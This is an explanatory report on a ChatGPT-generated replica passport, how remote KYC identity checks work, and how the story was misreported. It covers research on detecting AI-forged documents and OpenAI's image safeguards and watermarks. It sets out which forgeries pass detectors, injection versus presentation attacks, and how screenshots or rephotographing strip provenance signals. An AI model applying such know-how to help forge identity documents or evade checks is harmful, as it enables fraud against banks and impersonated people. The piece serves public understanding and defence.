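# Borys Musielak's ChatGPT-generated passport of April 2025 and the debate over online identity checks

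## What did Musielak show, and what did he only claim?

On 1 April 2025 Borys Musielak, a Polish entrepreneur and investor, posted on X a picture of a passport generated by ChatGPT. He said it was a replica of his own passport and had taken five minutes to make with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT's new image generator. He predicted that "most automated KYC systems would likely accept" it. KYC, or "know your customer", is the legal duty of banks, exchanges and similar firms to establish who their customers are. Many of them do this online, using a photograph of an identity document and a selfie. "Photo-based KYC is done. Game over," Musielak wrote. The Finanser, a blog by the financial commentator Chris Skinner, embeds the post with its date, and Paganini (2025), in *Expert used ChatGPT-4o to create a replica of his passport*, quotes it more fully.

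Within days, news sites reported that the passport had passed the identity checks at Revolut, a banking app, and Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. No evidence has emerged that it did, and Musielak later said he had never tried it on any system.

### How a remote identity check works

A remote identity check establishes who someone is online, usually from a picture of a document and a selfie. Banks, lenders, gambling sites, cryptocurrency exchanges and even online alcohol sellers use such checks, according to Trend Micro's *AI vs AI*, and the Covid-19 pandemic sped up their spread. Products differ, but the usual steps are these:

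1. The applicant photographs or films an identity document.
2. Software reads the printed text, such as the name, date of birth and document number.
3. Software tests whether the document looks authentic.
4. The applicant takes a selfie or a short video, and software compares the face with the portrait on the document.
5. A liveness check tests whether the selfie or video comes from a real person in front of the camera.

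Some firms also compare the applicant's details with outside anti-fraud databases. The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI (2023), say an online identity check should confirm that the person behind the screen and the document are both authentic and that they match.

Step 3 matters most for Musielak's picture. For a passport, part of this test checks the machine-readable zone, the lines of capital letters, digits and chevrons at the foot of the photo page. Some of the digits are check digits, calculated from the other characters by a fixed rule so that software can catch a misread or invented entry. IATA, the airlines' trade association, notes that check digits confirm the consistency of the data. A forger can produce correct check digits by following the published standard, so a correct zone doesn't show who printed the document.

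A phone camera cannot capture most of the stronger evidence that a passport is real. ANSSI and BSI's July 2025 follow-up, *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, points out that governments design identity documents mainly for inspection in person. A remote check cannot properly test raised surfaces, microprint or the page's response to ultraviolet and infrared light. The agencies prefer a chip check, in which a phone reads the passport's chip and software verifies the issuing state's digital signature on the data, though some countries' laws restrict this. Musielak's image has no chip, so a phone could not even begin this check on it.

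An attacker can use a forgery against a remote identity check in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a forged document, a screen or a mask to a real camera. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a forged image or video into the check in place of the camera's picture. *Threats and Security Considerations*, part of the identity guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, recommends authenticating the camera and searching incoming files for signs of forgery to counter injection. Against forged documents in general, it recommends testing the security features and confirming the person's details with an authoritative source. Musielak did not use his picture in either kind of attack, though somebody could have.

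### Four claims and one picture

Musielak claimed in his post that ChatGPT could make a realistic passport in minutes, that most automated checks would probably accept it, that selfies and video were no safer, and that "digitally verified identity, like eID wallets mandated by the EU" was the only viable way forward. The picture is good evidence that ChatGPT could make a realistic passport, but it doesn't support the rest of what he said.

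There is little dispute that the passport looked convincing on a screen. We have only Musielak's word that it took five minutes to make, but other people were posting generated identity cards within days, so the figure is easy to believe. Image models can still do this. In June 2026, Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* reported an audit in which most of the models tested, including ChatGPT, produced documents that looked authentic to human reviewers.

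Software does not look at a document the way a person scrolling through X does, so whether it would accept the passport is a separate question. In *Fake IDs with generative AI, the new trend of identity theft?*, a blog post written a few weeks after the story broke, the identity-check vendor Mobbeel describes running the picture through its own product. The software rejected the passport. It did not recognise the document's format, could not validate the date of birth, marked the nationality as invalid, and found several errors in the machine-readable zone, including a wrong check digit.

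This result is only weak evidence against Musielak's prediction. Mobbeel sells the product that passed the test, and one product's performance is little evidence of how "most" systems would perform. Mobbeel also does not explain how it obtained the picture. If it used a copy from social media, poor image quality could account for some of the errors, since a single misread character can make a check-digit test fail. But the errors are elementary, and a system can catch them without being able to detect AI images. If they were in the original, any system that properly read the machine-readable zone should have rejected it.

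The demonstration was also weaker than it sounded because Musielak copied his own passport. If he had sent a bank a faithful copy with his own selfie and the bank had accepted it, the bank would have opened an account for a correctly identified customer. That would still have been a serious failure of the authenticity test. But a fraudster needs a document in the name of someone else, or of a person who does not exist, that also passes the face comparison, the liveness check and any database lookup.

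Musielak showed a generated passport but no generated selfie or video, so his post only asserted its claim about those ("Static or video, it doesn't matter"). He may still have been right, but the evidence has to come from people who ran such attacks. The passport image does even less to support his claim about eID wallets, which are phone apps holding identity data that a state has issued or recognised and that a firm can verify cryptographically. Even if photographs of documents proved nothing, firms could still check the chip in the document. *Social buzzes with ChatGPT-generated passports and ID cards*, Biometric Update's report on the post, raised that option.

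### From "would likely accept" to "passed"

Some of the early coverage was accurate. CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language cryptocurrency site, called Musielak a businessman and reported only that the fake could pass automated checks. Biometric Update, a trade publication, called him an engineer and investor and wrote that he "claimed" it could pass them.

Other outlets changed both who Musielak was and what had happened to the passport. On 6 April Paganini called him a researcher and put "bypassing KYC" in the headline. The article quotes Musielak's "would likely accept" correctly, but a few paragraphs later it repeats a report, credited to "Tech News", that the passport had passed basic checks of the sort Revolut and Binance use, without noting the difference. Calling Musielak a researcher rather than an investor supports that report, because it suggests he had tested the passport and was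 not just predicting that it would probably work.

Five days later, Michael Kyprianou Law Firm's *AML & KYC In The Age Of Deepfakes* (2025) said Musielak had claimed that the document passed checks at Binance and Revolut. The firm noted that the claim was unverified, but Musielak's post does not contain it. Mobbeel also attributed the claim to him, without naming the platforms. The Finanser stated as fact that the passport had bypassed checks at major banking and fintech platforms, directly below an embedded post that does not say this.

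Later in 2025, when the story was circulating on social media again, *AI-Passport Scares Are Pushing For Digital IDs*, an article by L33tz for the financial-surveillance news site The Rage, traced the claim that the passport had passed identity checks to the Times of India. The newspaper had written in April that the fake was "so convincing that it bypassed basic KYC checks" at platforms such as Revolut and Binance. Musielak told L33tz, "They made it up." He said he had never tested the passport against any KYC system and was "sure that it would not pass any proper KYC". L33tz could not reach the newspaper for comment. The Times of India may not have been the first to print the claim, since Paganini credited "Tech News" for nearly the same wording.

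There is good reason to believe Musielak's denial, since the false version made his demonstration look far more impressive than it was. He did have some interest in denying it, because few people would want to be on record as having sent a bank a forged passport. In his April post he wrote that most automated systems would likely accept the replica "without blinking", but later that year he told L33tz that no proper KYC would. Both can be true only if most automated systems are not proper KYC. Perhaps Musielak thinks so, but that is a much narrower claim than "Game over", since it leaves room for photo-based checks that work. He also told L33tz that a professional could produce something "much better and maybe passable", so he was not certain that even a better forgery would pass.

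The story was still being repeated after it was corrected. In *AI-Generated Fake IDs*, written for the identity-check vendor Joinble a year after the post, Carter (2026) claims that a "security researcher" made a passport that passed automated checks at Revolut and Binance. Carter lists this among the "key findings" of an experiment that never took place, along with the claim that a matching selfie could be generated to defeat the face comparison.

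### Musielak's stake in the argument

The post was also openly an advertisement. Musielak is a founding partner of the investment fund SMOK Ventures. He called digitally verified identity the only way forward, named "our portfolio startup" Authologic as one of the companies ahead of the shift, and told firms running KYC that it was time to upgrade.

In October 2020, about three months after Authologic was founded, AIN.UA reported that SMOK and the venture builder App'n'roll had invested more than $460,000 in it. Authologic's platform then verified customers in several ways, including document scans and selfie matching, the methods Musielak would later call obsolete. By October 2024 the company was mainly promoting a single connection to many national electronic identity schemes, alongside chip scanning, face biometrics and liveness checks. That month it raised $8.2 million in a round led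 by the venture firm OpenOcean, and Biometric Update's *Polish startup raises $8.2M to combat AI-driven fraud with digital ID* lists SMOK among the investors. *Warsaw-based startup Authologic secures €7.6M round led by OpenOcean* (Laoun, 2024) quotes SMOK's LinkedIn comment on the deal, which said that in an era when generative AI can produce any image in seconds, "old-fashioned authentication tools online don't work anymore".

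So SMOK was making this argument five months before the passport existed, and had a financial interest in it. That is a reason to want an independent test before accepting that "most" systems would fail, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. People often invest in what they believe, and Musielak told his readers about the connection. The same caution applies to Mobbeel, whose business depends on document pictures remaining useful, and to Joinble, which sells a defence against the fakes it describes.

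Readers of the coverage often could not apply that caution. Biometric Update's report on the passport named SMOK Ventures but left out Authologic, whose funding round it had covered the previous autumn. The law firm cited Musielak's demonstration and endorsed eID wallets without mentioning that he had invested in a company that connects businesses to them.

### The Indian identity cards

In the same week, users in India were posting fake Aadhaar and PAN cards made with ChatGPT. Aadhaar is India's 12-digit national identity number, linked to a person's demographic and biometric data, and PAN is the country's tax number. Many of the cards were plainly jokes. DNA India describes cards for OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the ancient mathematician Aryabhatta and the film villain Mogambo, and Business Today's *AI and fake IDs* (2025) says people might have made the cards in jest. Oneindia's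 *Can ChatGPT Create Aadhaar Cards & PAN Cards?* reproduces an X post of 4 April in which a user insisted that ChatGPT could not make identity cards at all and that somebody had staged the pictures.

Some of the people who made these cards may have been copying Musielak, but the link is weaker than Biometric Update's word "copycats" suggests. Republic World's *Now, ChatGPT Is Being Misused to Create Fake Aadhaar, PAN Cards* (2025) connects the cards to the fashion for portraits in the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli, which had millions of people trying the same image generator. An X user had already posted about fake invoices, school certificates and visa documents on 31 March, the day before Musielak's passport appeared. New Indian cards also kept appearing after ChatGPT had, according to Paganini, begun refusing requests like Musielak's.

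The cards had the same weakness as the passport. They closely resembled real ones, but DNA India found that they lacked the QR code, microtext and date of issue, and thought they might fail verification for that reason. Similar fears arose again in November 2025, when users made Aadhaar and PAN cards with Google's Nano Banana Pro. The OECD's *Google's AI Tool Sparks Identity Fraud Fears in India* (2025) records the episode.

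## Can AI-generated documents and selfies pass a remote check?

Forged documents pass some remote checks, and did so before ChatGPT could generate an image of a passport. How often AI-generated documents would pass is much less clear. Mobbeel's rejection of Musielak's image was a single test of one product, and Musielak never tested the image himself. Three research papers from 2026 provide more evidence, though none tested the commercial products that banks and exchanges buy.

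### What a document examiner can see

In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) inspected the output of public image models by eye, as a document examiner would. Some models had to produce a whole document from a description. Others had to place an existing document in a realistic scene, replace a portrait or add text.

The models were good at layout and colour but bad at the details that make a document hard to counterfeit. Real documents carry microtext, which is too small to read comfortably without magnification, and fine background patterns that often run across the portrait. When Vinogradov had models replace the portrait on real documents, they smoothed these patterns away and made the microtext unreadable, even outside the area they were supposed to change. The generated portraits also had the even grain of a digital image, whereas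 inkjet portraits have an irregular grain of tiny dots and laser-engraved portraits have a different texture. Documents made from scratch were even cruder. Many contained nonsense text, and several models put bears on a "California" driving licence.

Vinogradov concludes that unmodified image models pose a limited threat to checks that examine materials and texture. This finding is narrow because the study presents chosen examples, without measuring how many forgeries would pass or testing any against KYC software. Privacy rules kept Vinogradov from publishing the trials on real documents, so nobody else can inspect them. The one OpenAI model included, GPT Image 1.5, appears only in the appendices, where it generates a California-style licence and alters the raised numbers on a plastic card. Companies have released newer image models since the paper came out in January 2026.

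A more basic problem, which Vinogradov acknowledges, is that blur, compression and poor lighting hide microtext and print texture on genuine and forged documents alike. An examiner can tell from a sharp image that the microtext is missing, but nobody can tell from a bad phone photograph. A check that accepts bad photographs therefore loses most of the evidence this study relies on.

In *IDSPACE*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, the model Musielak named in his post, a sample identity card and asked for a similar one with fictional details. It moved several fields and kept the old expiry date. A related OpenAI model, GPT-image-1, changed all the personal details but also changed the background design, which a person would easily notice. Both got the fonts wrong. One card is a very small sample, but Mobbeel reported the same sort of elementary errors in Musielak's passport.

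Generative models have more trouble with non-Latin scripts. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) reports 200 attempts to have such models write text into the fields of identity documents. The models rendered the characters correctly in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. Any reader of Bengali could spot such a forgery, but this weakness doesn't help detect a fake British passport.

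### What detection software misses

Most remote checks use software for at least the first look at a document, so an examiner's verdict only partly shows whether a fake would pass. Das and colleagues also ran the most useful public test of such software. They reconstructed card designs from public reference images, used generative editing to replace the text and faces, and printed the results on plastic. They photographed the 140 resulting cards with four devices, producing 560 pictures, and added 136 pictures of genuine documents. They then tested nine publicly available detectors on the full set. Four were general-purpose AI models from OpenAI and Google, which the researchers asked to judge whether each document was authentic. The other five were more specialised image-analysis systems.

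A check's false acceptance rate, which the technical papers call APCER, is the share of forgeries it passes as genuine. Its false rejection rate, called BPCER, is the share of genuine documents it rejects. A detector gives each picture a score, and whoever runs it decides how high the score must be for a document to pass. Requiring a higher score stops more forgeries but also turns away more honest people.

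| Detector | Forgeries passed, default setting | Genuine documents rejected, default setting | Genuine documents rejected when only 1% of forgeries pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.1% | 5.9% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.1% | 0.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 17.7% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 2.9% | 100.0% |
| DINOv2 | 27.1% | 38.2% | 97.1% |
| AS-DPAD | 27.9% | 32.4% | 79.4% |
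| EdgeDoc | 30.7% | 76.5% | 97.8% |
| Sunlight | 25.0% | 61.8% | 94.1% |
| Two-Branch | 32.1% | 82.4% | 100.0% |

At its default setting, GPT-5 passed 37% of the forgeries (208 of the 560 pictures) and rejected 6% of the genuine documents (8 of 136). At those rates, a bank with 1,000 honest applicants and ten forgers would turn away about 59 of the honest applicants and let in about four of the forgers. If the bank tightened the threshold to pass only 1% of forgeries, it would keep out nearly all ten forgers, but it would also reject 78% of genuine documents, or about 782 of the honest applicants. If it passed 10% of forgeries, it would still reject about 265 honest applicants.

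No other detector in the table is good enough to use alone either. GPT-5 Mini rejected no genuine documents at the default setting, but mostly because it leaned towards accepting everything. Two-Branch, one of the specialised detectors, rejected 82% of genuine documents and only 68% of forgeries, so an honest applicant had a worse chance of passing than a forger did. (The paper's abstract puts even the strongest models' false acceptance rate above 25%, which is slightly too high, since Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 24.3%.)

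These rates don't apply to Revolut or Binance, because the detectors are public models, not commercial KYC products, and had not been trained on these cards. Das and colleagues point out that in earlier competitions, systems trained on large private collections of documents clearly beat those trained on public data. Commercial products therefore probably do better than the detectors in the table, but we don't know by how much. OpenAI and Google have also released stronger models than the ones in the test. A real check can also catch a forger in ways other than judging the picture of the document.

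Every forgery in the test was a presentation attack with a printed card. Printing and photographing a card leave traces of ink, plastic and lighting that software can learn to recognise. An image used in an injection attack has none of these traces, so detectors that depend on them do little to stop it. Because Musielak's passport existed only as an image file, the test is a poor guide to how it would have fared in an injection attack.

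The sample is also effectively smaller than 560 pictures, because four photographs of the same card are not four independent forgeries. The researchers call the experiment a stress test, not a certification of anything in use.

Xie and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could tell real identity documents from synthetic ones made by their system, IDSPACE. The system fills document templates with invented personal details, so that companies can test fraud detectors without collecting real people's papers. GPT-4o was right 47% of the time, and 59% at best after seeing examples of each kind. Guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o did poorly as a detector, but this isn't evidence about ChatGPT's forgeries, because no image generator drew these documents. The "real" ones apparently came from MIDV, a research collection of mock-ups, so GPT-4o may have been comparing two sets of artificial documents.

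Xie and colleagues found that a copy can look like the original document and still get a different verdict from a fraud detector, since software can react strongly to details that barely affect how a document looks. They made copies of test documents and ran both versions through five detectors. When they tuned the copies only to resemble the originals, the detectors gave both versions the same verdict 65% of the time on average. When they also tuned for matching verdicts, agreement rose to between 81% and 96%, depending on which detectors guided the tuning.

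This also explains why Vinogradov's seemingly reassuring results are compatible with the seemingly alarming ones from Das and colleagues. An examiner knows what the microtext on a particular document should look like and notices when it is missing. A detector depends on its training data, and most public training sets consist of photographed printouts and screens, with few AI-made forgeries. A flaw can therefore be obvious under magnification without affecting the software's score. Vinogradov expected this, and warned that some verification platforms seem to judge mainly by general appearance. If that is right, a forger's chances depend at least as much on how carefully a firm checks documents as on how good the image generator is.

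### Forgeries that people actually used

A forged ID did pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check about a year before the false reports that Musielak's passport had passed one at a different exchange. In February 2024, 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* revealed that a website called OnlyFake was selling pictures of fake identity documents for $15. Some looked like photos the buyer had taken of a card on a carpet. 404 Media used one of the site's forgeries to pass the identity check at the exchange OKX. PetaPixel's *‘OnlyFake’ is Pumping Out Hyper-Realistic Fake IDs, Photos Included* (2024) identifies the document as a British passport.

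Biometric Update reported that Jumio, an identity-check vendor that reportedly supplies OKX, pointed to the exchange's own infrastructure, while OKX said it was investigating. Former OKX employees have since said that the exchange tightened its checks after the test, according to *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (Antipov, 2026).

The case shows that a picture of a passport that never existed could pass a large exchange's check. It is much weaker evidence that generative AI can produce such a picture. OnlyFake advertised "neural networks", but Resistant AI's *The truth about OnlyFake and generative AI fraud* quotes 404 Media as saying at the time that it had seen no evidence of generative AI tools. Resistant AI, which sells software that detects forged documents, concluded that the site layered text, portrait, signature and hologram on ready-made templates, and that AI supplied at most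 the portraits and signatures. Indra (2025), in *Chasing OnlyFake*, also for Resistant AI, traced the business to an ordinary template shop of 2021 and judged its talk of AI to be mostly marketing.

The owner, a Ukrainian named Yuriy Nazarenko, gives largely the same account. He told Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, that he started by editing passports by hand in Photoshop, sometimes spending a week on one. He then made templates, built a website that filled them in automatically, and added generative AI once it became mainstream. According to Antipov, the AI made faces and backgrounds. It may have made the pictures more believable and certainly helped to sell them, but the passport page itself came from a template.

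In 2024, a fraudster could already pay $15 for a forgery built on the layout of a real document. A year later, ChatGPT mainly made forgeries easier to get, since a person no longer needed to find a criminal seller or pay one in cryptocurrency. The quality did not necessarily improve, because a template can keep a real document's patterns and typography, which Vinogradov's image models damaged.

Nazarenko pleaded guilty in New York in February 2026 to conspiring to commit identity-document fraud, and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. The announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, says OnlyFake's documents let customers get around KYC programmes. It gives a total of at least about 10,000 documents by 2024, a modest number for a site that had claimed to make up to 20,000 a day. It doesn't mention AI, but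 Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* calls the site "artificial intelligence-driven". In June the judge sentenced Nazarenko to the year already spent in jail.

Some of his customers were apparently North Korean. In February 2024 a group of United Nations experts told OnlyFake in writing that North Korean IT workers were using its documents to register on freelance sites, social networks and payment systems, and to find work under false names. Nazarenko refused to give the experts the information they wanted, Antipov reports.

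In another case, in 2025, suspected members of Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, did use ChatGPT to forge a South Korean military identity card for phishing emails. Das and colleagues describe the targets as people in the defence sector. The card only had to look right to somebody reading an email, and no KYC system examined it. Image generators are good at that kind of deception because the victim sees the layout and colours and has no reason to zoom in on the background pattern.

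### Selfies and video

The studies above tested only documents, so their error rates do not apply to faces. Musielak's claim that selfies and video were no safer needs separate evidence.

People had beaten video checks before the current image generators existed. In 2022 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, reported that one of its researchers had defeated six video-identification services and used the method to open a test subject's electronic health record.

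Face-swapping software has since made such attacks easier to attempt. It replaces the attacker's face with someone else's as the video runs, so the false face blinks and turns when the attacker does, including when a liveness check asks for a turn of the head. An analysis of 17 face-swapping tools, published by the World Economic Forum in 2026, concluded that even moderate-quality swaps could deceive some biometric systems under certain conditions if the attacker also injected the video.

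That supports part of what Musielak said, since a moving face doesn't prove that a real person is in front of the camera. But his "it doesn't matter" is a much broader claim than "some systems, under certain conditions". Because the attack requires injecting the video, a system can also stop it by authenticating the camera, as NIST recommends, even if it doesn't recognise that the face is false.

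## What did OpenAI say and change?

OpenAI launched the image generator on 25 March 2025, a week before Musielak posted his passport. The same day, it published a system card, which is a developer's own account of a model's risks and safeguards. *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) lists three abilities that made the generator riskier than OpenAI's earlier DALL·E models, all of them useful to a forger. The model could alter uploaded pictures and produce images that looked like photographs. It could also follow detailed instructions and write legible text, which earlier image models had struggled to do.

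OpenAI's examples of harm from these abilities were altered photographs that hurt the people in them and instructions for making weapons. It did not connect the abilities with forged documents, which the card's section on illicit activities does not mention. That section covers weapons, violent wrongdoing and theft.

The safeguards could stop an image at three stages. The chat model that reads a user's message could refuse to call the image generator. If it did call the generator, classifiers checked the request and could block it before any image was made. Another model, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its content policies, then checked the finished image and could withhold it.

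These layers check for breaches of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's 2025 image policy, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, barred users from editing pictures of real people without their consent and from making images to impersonate or defraud others. Musielak used his own face and defrauded nobody, so he did not obviously break either rule. A finished picture of a passport also doesn't show who asked for it or how they plan to use it.

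OpenAI's tests provide little evidence about passports. The human-made test of illicit instructions had 25 examples, and the safeguards scored 99.9%. A single pass through 25 examples can't produce a score between 96% and 100%, so the figure presumably means a perfect score. A system that failed 11% of the time would still pass all 25 examples about once in twenty tries, so a perfect score is less reassuring than it sounds. In an automated test of 309 examples, the full set of safeguards scored 97.7%.

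Across all the human testers' examples, adding the chat model's refusals cut the rate of unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised the rate at which the system refused acceptable requests from 5.9% to 14.4%.

### The fake receipts

OpenAI made most of its public statements that spring in response to an argument about fake restaurant receipts. On 29 March an X user showed that ChatGPT's image generator could produce them and wrote that too many real-world checks relied on "real images" as proof. The user concluded, "That era is over." TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts* reproduces the post. Musielak made nearly the same argument about passports a few days later.

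OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson told TechCrunch that every image included metadata showing that ChatGPT had made it, and that the company "takes action" when users break its usage policies. Christianson also defended letting people make fake receipts. Neowin's *OpenAI defends usage of improved image generator to create fake receipts* reports that the aim was to "give users as much creative freedom as possible", and TechRadar quotes Christianson's suggestion that fake receipts could help in "teaching people about financial literacy". The financial literacy defence is weak, because a budgeting lesson doesn't need a receipt realistic enough to fool an accounts department.

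OpenAI again cited "creative freedom" in Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025), which covered fake job offers, cryptocurrency advertisements and receipts. The company said it monitored the images people made and would keep refining its policies.

None of these statements was about passports. OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly on Musielak's post or announced any change because of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* does describe a scam network that generated images of forged documents, including passports and legal notices. Its members ran fake dating profiles and posed as investment experts and police. They targeted people through messaging apps, so the forgeries presumably had to convince victims rather than a bank's software.

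### Refusals and "sample" marks

Biometric Update reported that, in response to Musielak's experiment, ChatGPT soon began rejecting requests for forged documents. Some new images also had "sample", "not for official use" or "demo" written across them. The outlet said only that OpenAI "may have" introduced the labels, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have confirmed either change.

The refusals may not have been a response to Musielak. When Axios began testing the generator on 1 April, the day of his post, ChatGPT would not copy a New Jersey driving licence. It offered a "generic template" with a fictional name instead, and the result was not very believable. But it readily produced a document showing that Apple had hired somebody as a software engineer. So ChatGPT was already refusing at least some requests for identity documents at about the time Musielak got his passport. OpenAI may have tightened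 the rules afterwards, but the reports could just as well mean that the refusals were inconsistent from the start and more people noticed them once the passport was news.

Journalists in India had similar experiences with Aadhaar cards. Outlook Money's *ChatGPT can generate fake Aadhaar, PAN cards* reports that ChatGPT declined to make one, and IT Voice received the reply "Creating fake IDs is illegal and against OpenAI's policies." That reply came from the chatbot, not the company, and chatbots can be wrong about their own rules. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* list fake IDs, but as goods that merchants may not sell.

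The "sample" marks are harder to explain, because an outsider can't tell from the pictures where they came from. OpenAI could have added an instruction to include them. The chat model could also have included them in its request to the image model without any new instruction, as a compromise like the template it offered Axios. Or the image model could have copied them from the specimen documents that governments publish.

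Whatever OpenAI changed did not stop ChatGPT from producing fake passports. On 14 April, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Image Generator Enables Creation of Fake Passports* (Maor, 2025) reported that the security firm Cato Networks had obtained a convincingly altered passport image from ChatGPT.

### The safeguards in 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026 and described its safeguards in more detail in the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). The company wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and generated 3,112 images from them. An automated grader judged that 685 of these broke the rules, and the safeguards caught 658 of the 685, or 96%.

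In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons and can search the web before it draws, the safeguards caught a smaller share, 406 of 464. But the model also produced far fewer forbidden images, because OpenAI trains it to turn harmful requests into harmless ones. In both modes, about 99% of attempts ended with either an acceptable picture or a blocked one.

About a week after the launch, a reporter made more than 100 fraudulent images "with little effort" for The Atlantic's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026). They included prescriptions, bank alerts, identity cards and passports. Many contained small mistakes, such as the wrong sales tax on a receipt. The reporter doubted that the fake driving licence would fool airport security, but thought it might fool a hotel receptionist who accepted a photo of an ID instead of the card.

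A fake cheque was circulating at the same time. Asianet Newsable's *AI-Generated ₹69,000 Cheque Sparks Fresh Fears of Digital Fraud* describes an X user's picture of a UCO Bank cheque with an account number and the machine-readable strip at the bottom. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bank Cheque Sparks Fraud Concerns in India* classifies the episode as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported harm.

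The 96% of forbidden images that the system caught in OpenAI's test is consistent with the hundred forgeries it made for one journalist. The test covered every kind of forbidden image, including sex and violence, and the card has no separate figure for identity documents. The 96% is also a share of the images that the grader judged to be violations, so a fake driving licence would not count as a miss if the grader mistook it for a harmless design exercise. The Atlantic did not report how many requests ChatGPT refused, so its hundred images don't give a failure rate either.

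When the reporter asked how this had been possible, OpenAI replied that its goal was "to give users as much creative freedom as possible" while enforcing its usage policies. It had used almost the same words about receipts 13 months earlier.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published with the next model in September 2026, breaks the results down by type of harm. It covers two versions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) recommends Flare to developers as the default for most uses and Sunburst for work that needs more precise editing. A forged passport would presumably fall under "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", although the card doesn't say so and again gives no figure for identity documents. Both new versions did worse in this category than in any other:

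| Model | Unsafe images shown, wrongdoing | Unsafe images shown, all categories |
|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 2.45% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 2.86% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 3.27% | 1.41% |

The apparent decline on wrongdoing is small. The percentages match a test of 245 prompts in which the three models showed six, seven and eight unsafe images. OpenAI reports that the differences are not statistically significant, so the results establish neither a decline nor an improvement.

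Two other changes in Images 2.5 matter more for documents. OpenAI added a check that examines an uploaded picture together with the requested edit, which should make it easier to spot someone altering an identity card. It also advertises the model as better at changing only what the user asked for. If that holds for details as small as microtext, the damage that Vinogradov saw in edited documents will become a less useful sign of forgery.

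OpenAI says people make more than 3 billion images a week with its tools. It has not published what share of them are usable forged documents that got past its safeguards. At a hypothetical rate of one in a million, there would be more than 3,000 a week.

### Can a bank tell that ChatGPT made a picture?

OpenAI's other defence is to mark its images so that people can recognise them later. Since 2024, starting with DALL·E 3, it has attached C2PA metadata to its generated images. This signed record inside the image file can show which company issued it, that AI made the picture, and when. The signature lets software detect tampering with the record. Musielak's passport should therefore have carried such a record when it left ChatGPT, and a bank that received the original file and read the record could have rejected it without examining the passport.

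The metadata helps only if someone checks it, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* pointed out in 2025 that reading it takes a special tool. OpenAI also had an internal tool for recognising its own images, but The Decoder found it unclear who used it or when.

The record is also easy to lose. OpenAI acknowledged in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that uploads, resizing, format changes and screenshots can remove or break it. In May 2026 the company therefore added SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, which is part of the image itself. Images 2.0 had launched a month earlier with an invisible watermark, but OpenAI described that watermark alongside its internal tools. When it added SynthID, OpenAI released a web page where anyone can upload a picture and check it for both the record and the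 SynthID watermark.

How much a bank can learn depends on what reaches it:

| What the bank receives | C2PA metadata | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The original file from ChatGPT | Present | Present since May 2026 |
| A screenshot | Usually lost | Designed to survive, but may weaken |
| A cropped or compressed copy | May be lost | May survive |
| A new photograph of a print or screen | Lost, because the camera creates a new file | Unclear: OpenAI gives no test result |
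| A picture from another company's model | No OpenAI record | No OpenAI watermark |

Many banks receive a new photograph, since their apps ask customers to photograph the document on the spot. In a presentation attack with a printed forgery, the metadata doesn't help, and detection depends on whether the watermark survives printing and a phone camera. The signals are more useful when a bank lets customers upload a file, or when an attacker injects one. Even then, they mainly help catch careless forgers who send the picture more or less as ChatGPT made it.

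Until July 2026, bank staff would have had to check each picture by hand on OpenAI's website. OpenAI then opened the check to other companies' software, so a bank can now run it automatically. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, mentions strict request limits, which companies can apply to raise, and advises human review for high-stakes decisions. A bank would also have to send its applicants' identity documents to OpenAI, which its privacy lawyers may object to. It can check the C2PA record without sending them to OpenAI, because other tools can read that record too.

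A positive result is strong evidence that a picture has been through OpenAI's tools. OpenAI's help page *C2PA nas imagens do ChatGPT* describes errors as rare. But a positive result doesn't prove forgery, because an honest applicant might have asked ChatGPT to straighten or brighten a photo of a real passport. The bank could ask that person for a new photo.

A negative result is very weak evidence that a picture was not AI-generated. OpenAI says a picture with no signal may still have come from ChatGPT, and the tool does not detect pictures made by other companies' models. A copy of Musielak's passport saved from X would probably test negative today, because the picture is older than the watermark and the upload may have removed the metadata.

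Google also puts SynthID in its images, and The Atlantic's reporter found Google's own detector quite effective on them. A bank could run both companies' checks, but The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* observed that many other toolmakers have little incentive to mark their images. Neither check would catch a forgery made from a template without an image generator, like OnlyFake's early ones.

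## Should photographs be replaced as proof of identity, and by what?

Musielak wanted firms to stop checking pictures altogether and ask instead for data digitally signed by a state. He had invested in a company that sells this service. Others would keep the pictures and demand more of them. Privacy campaigners worry more about the digital IDs that might replace passports than about fake passports.

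### Checking a signature instead of a picture

Most passports issued today have a chip that stores the details and portrait from the photo page. A chip check usually goes like this:

1. The phone's camera reads the machine-readable zone. Software uses the document number, date of birth and expiry date to unlock the chip, so a stranger can't read a passport through its owner's bag.
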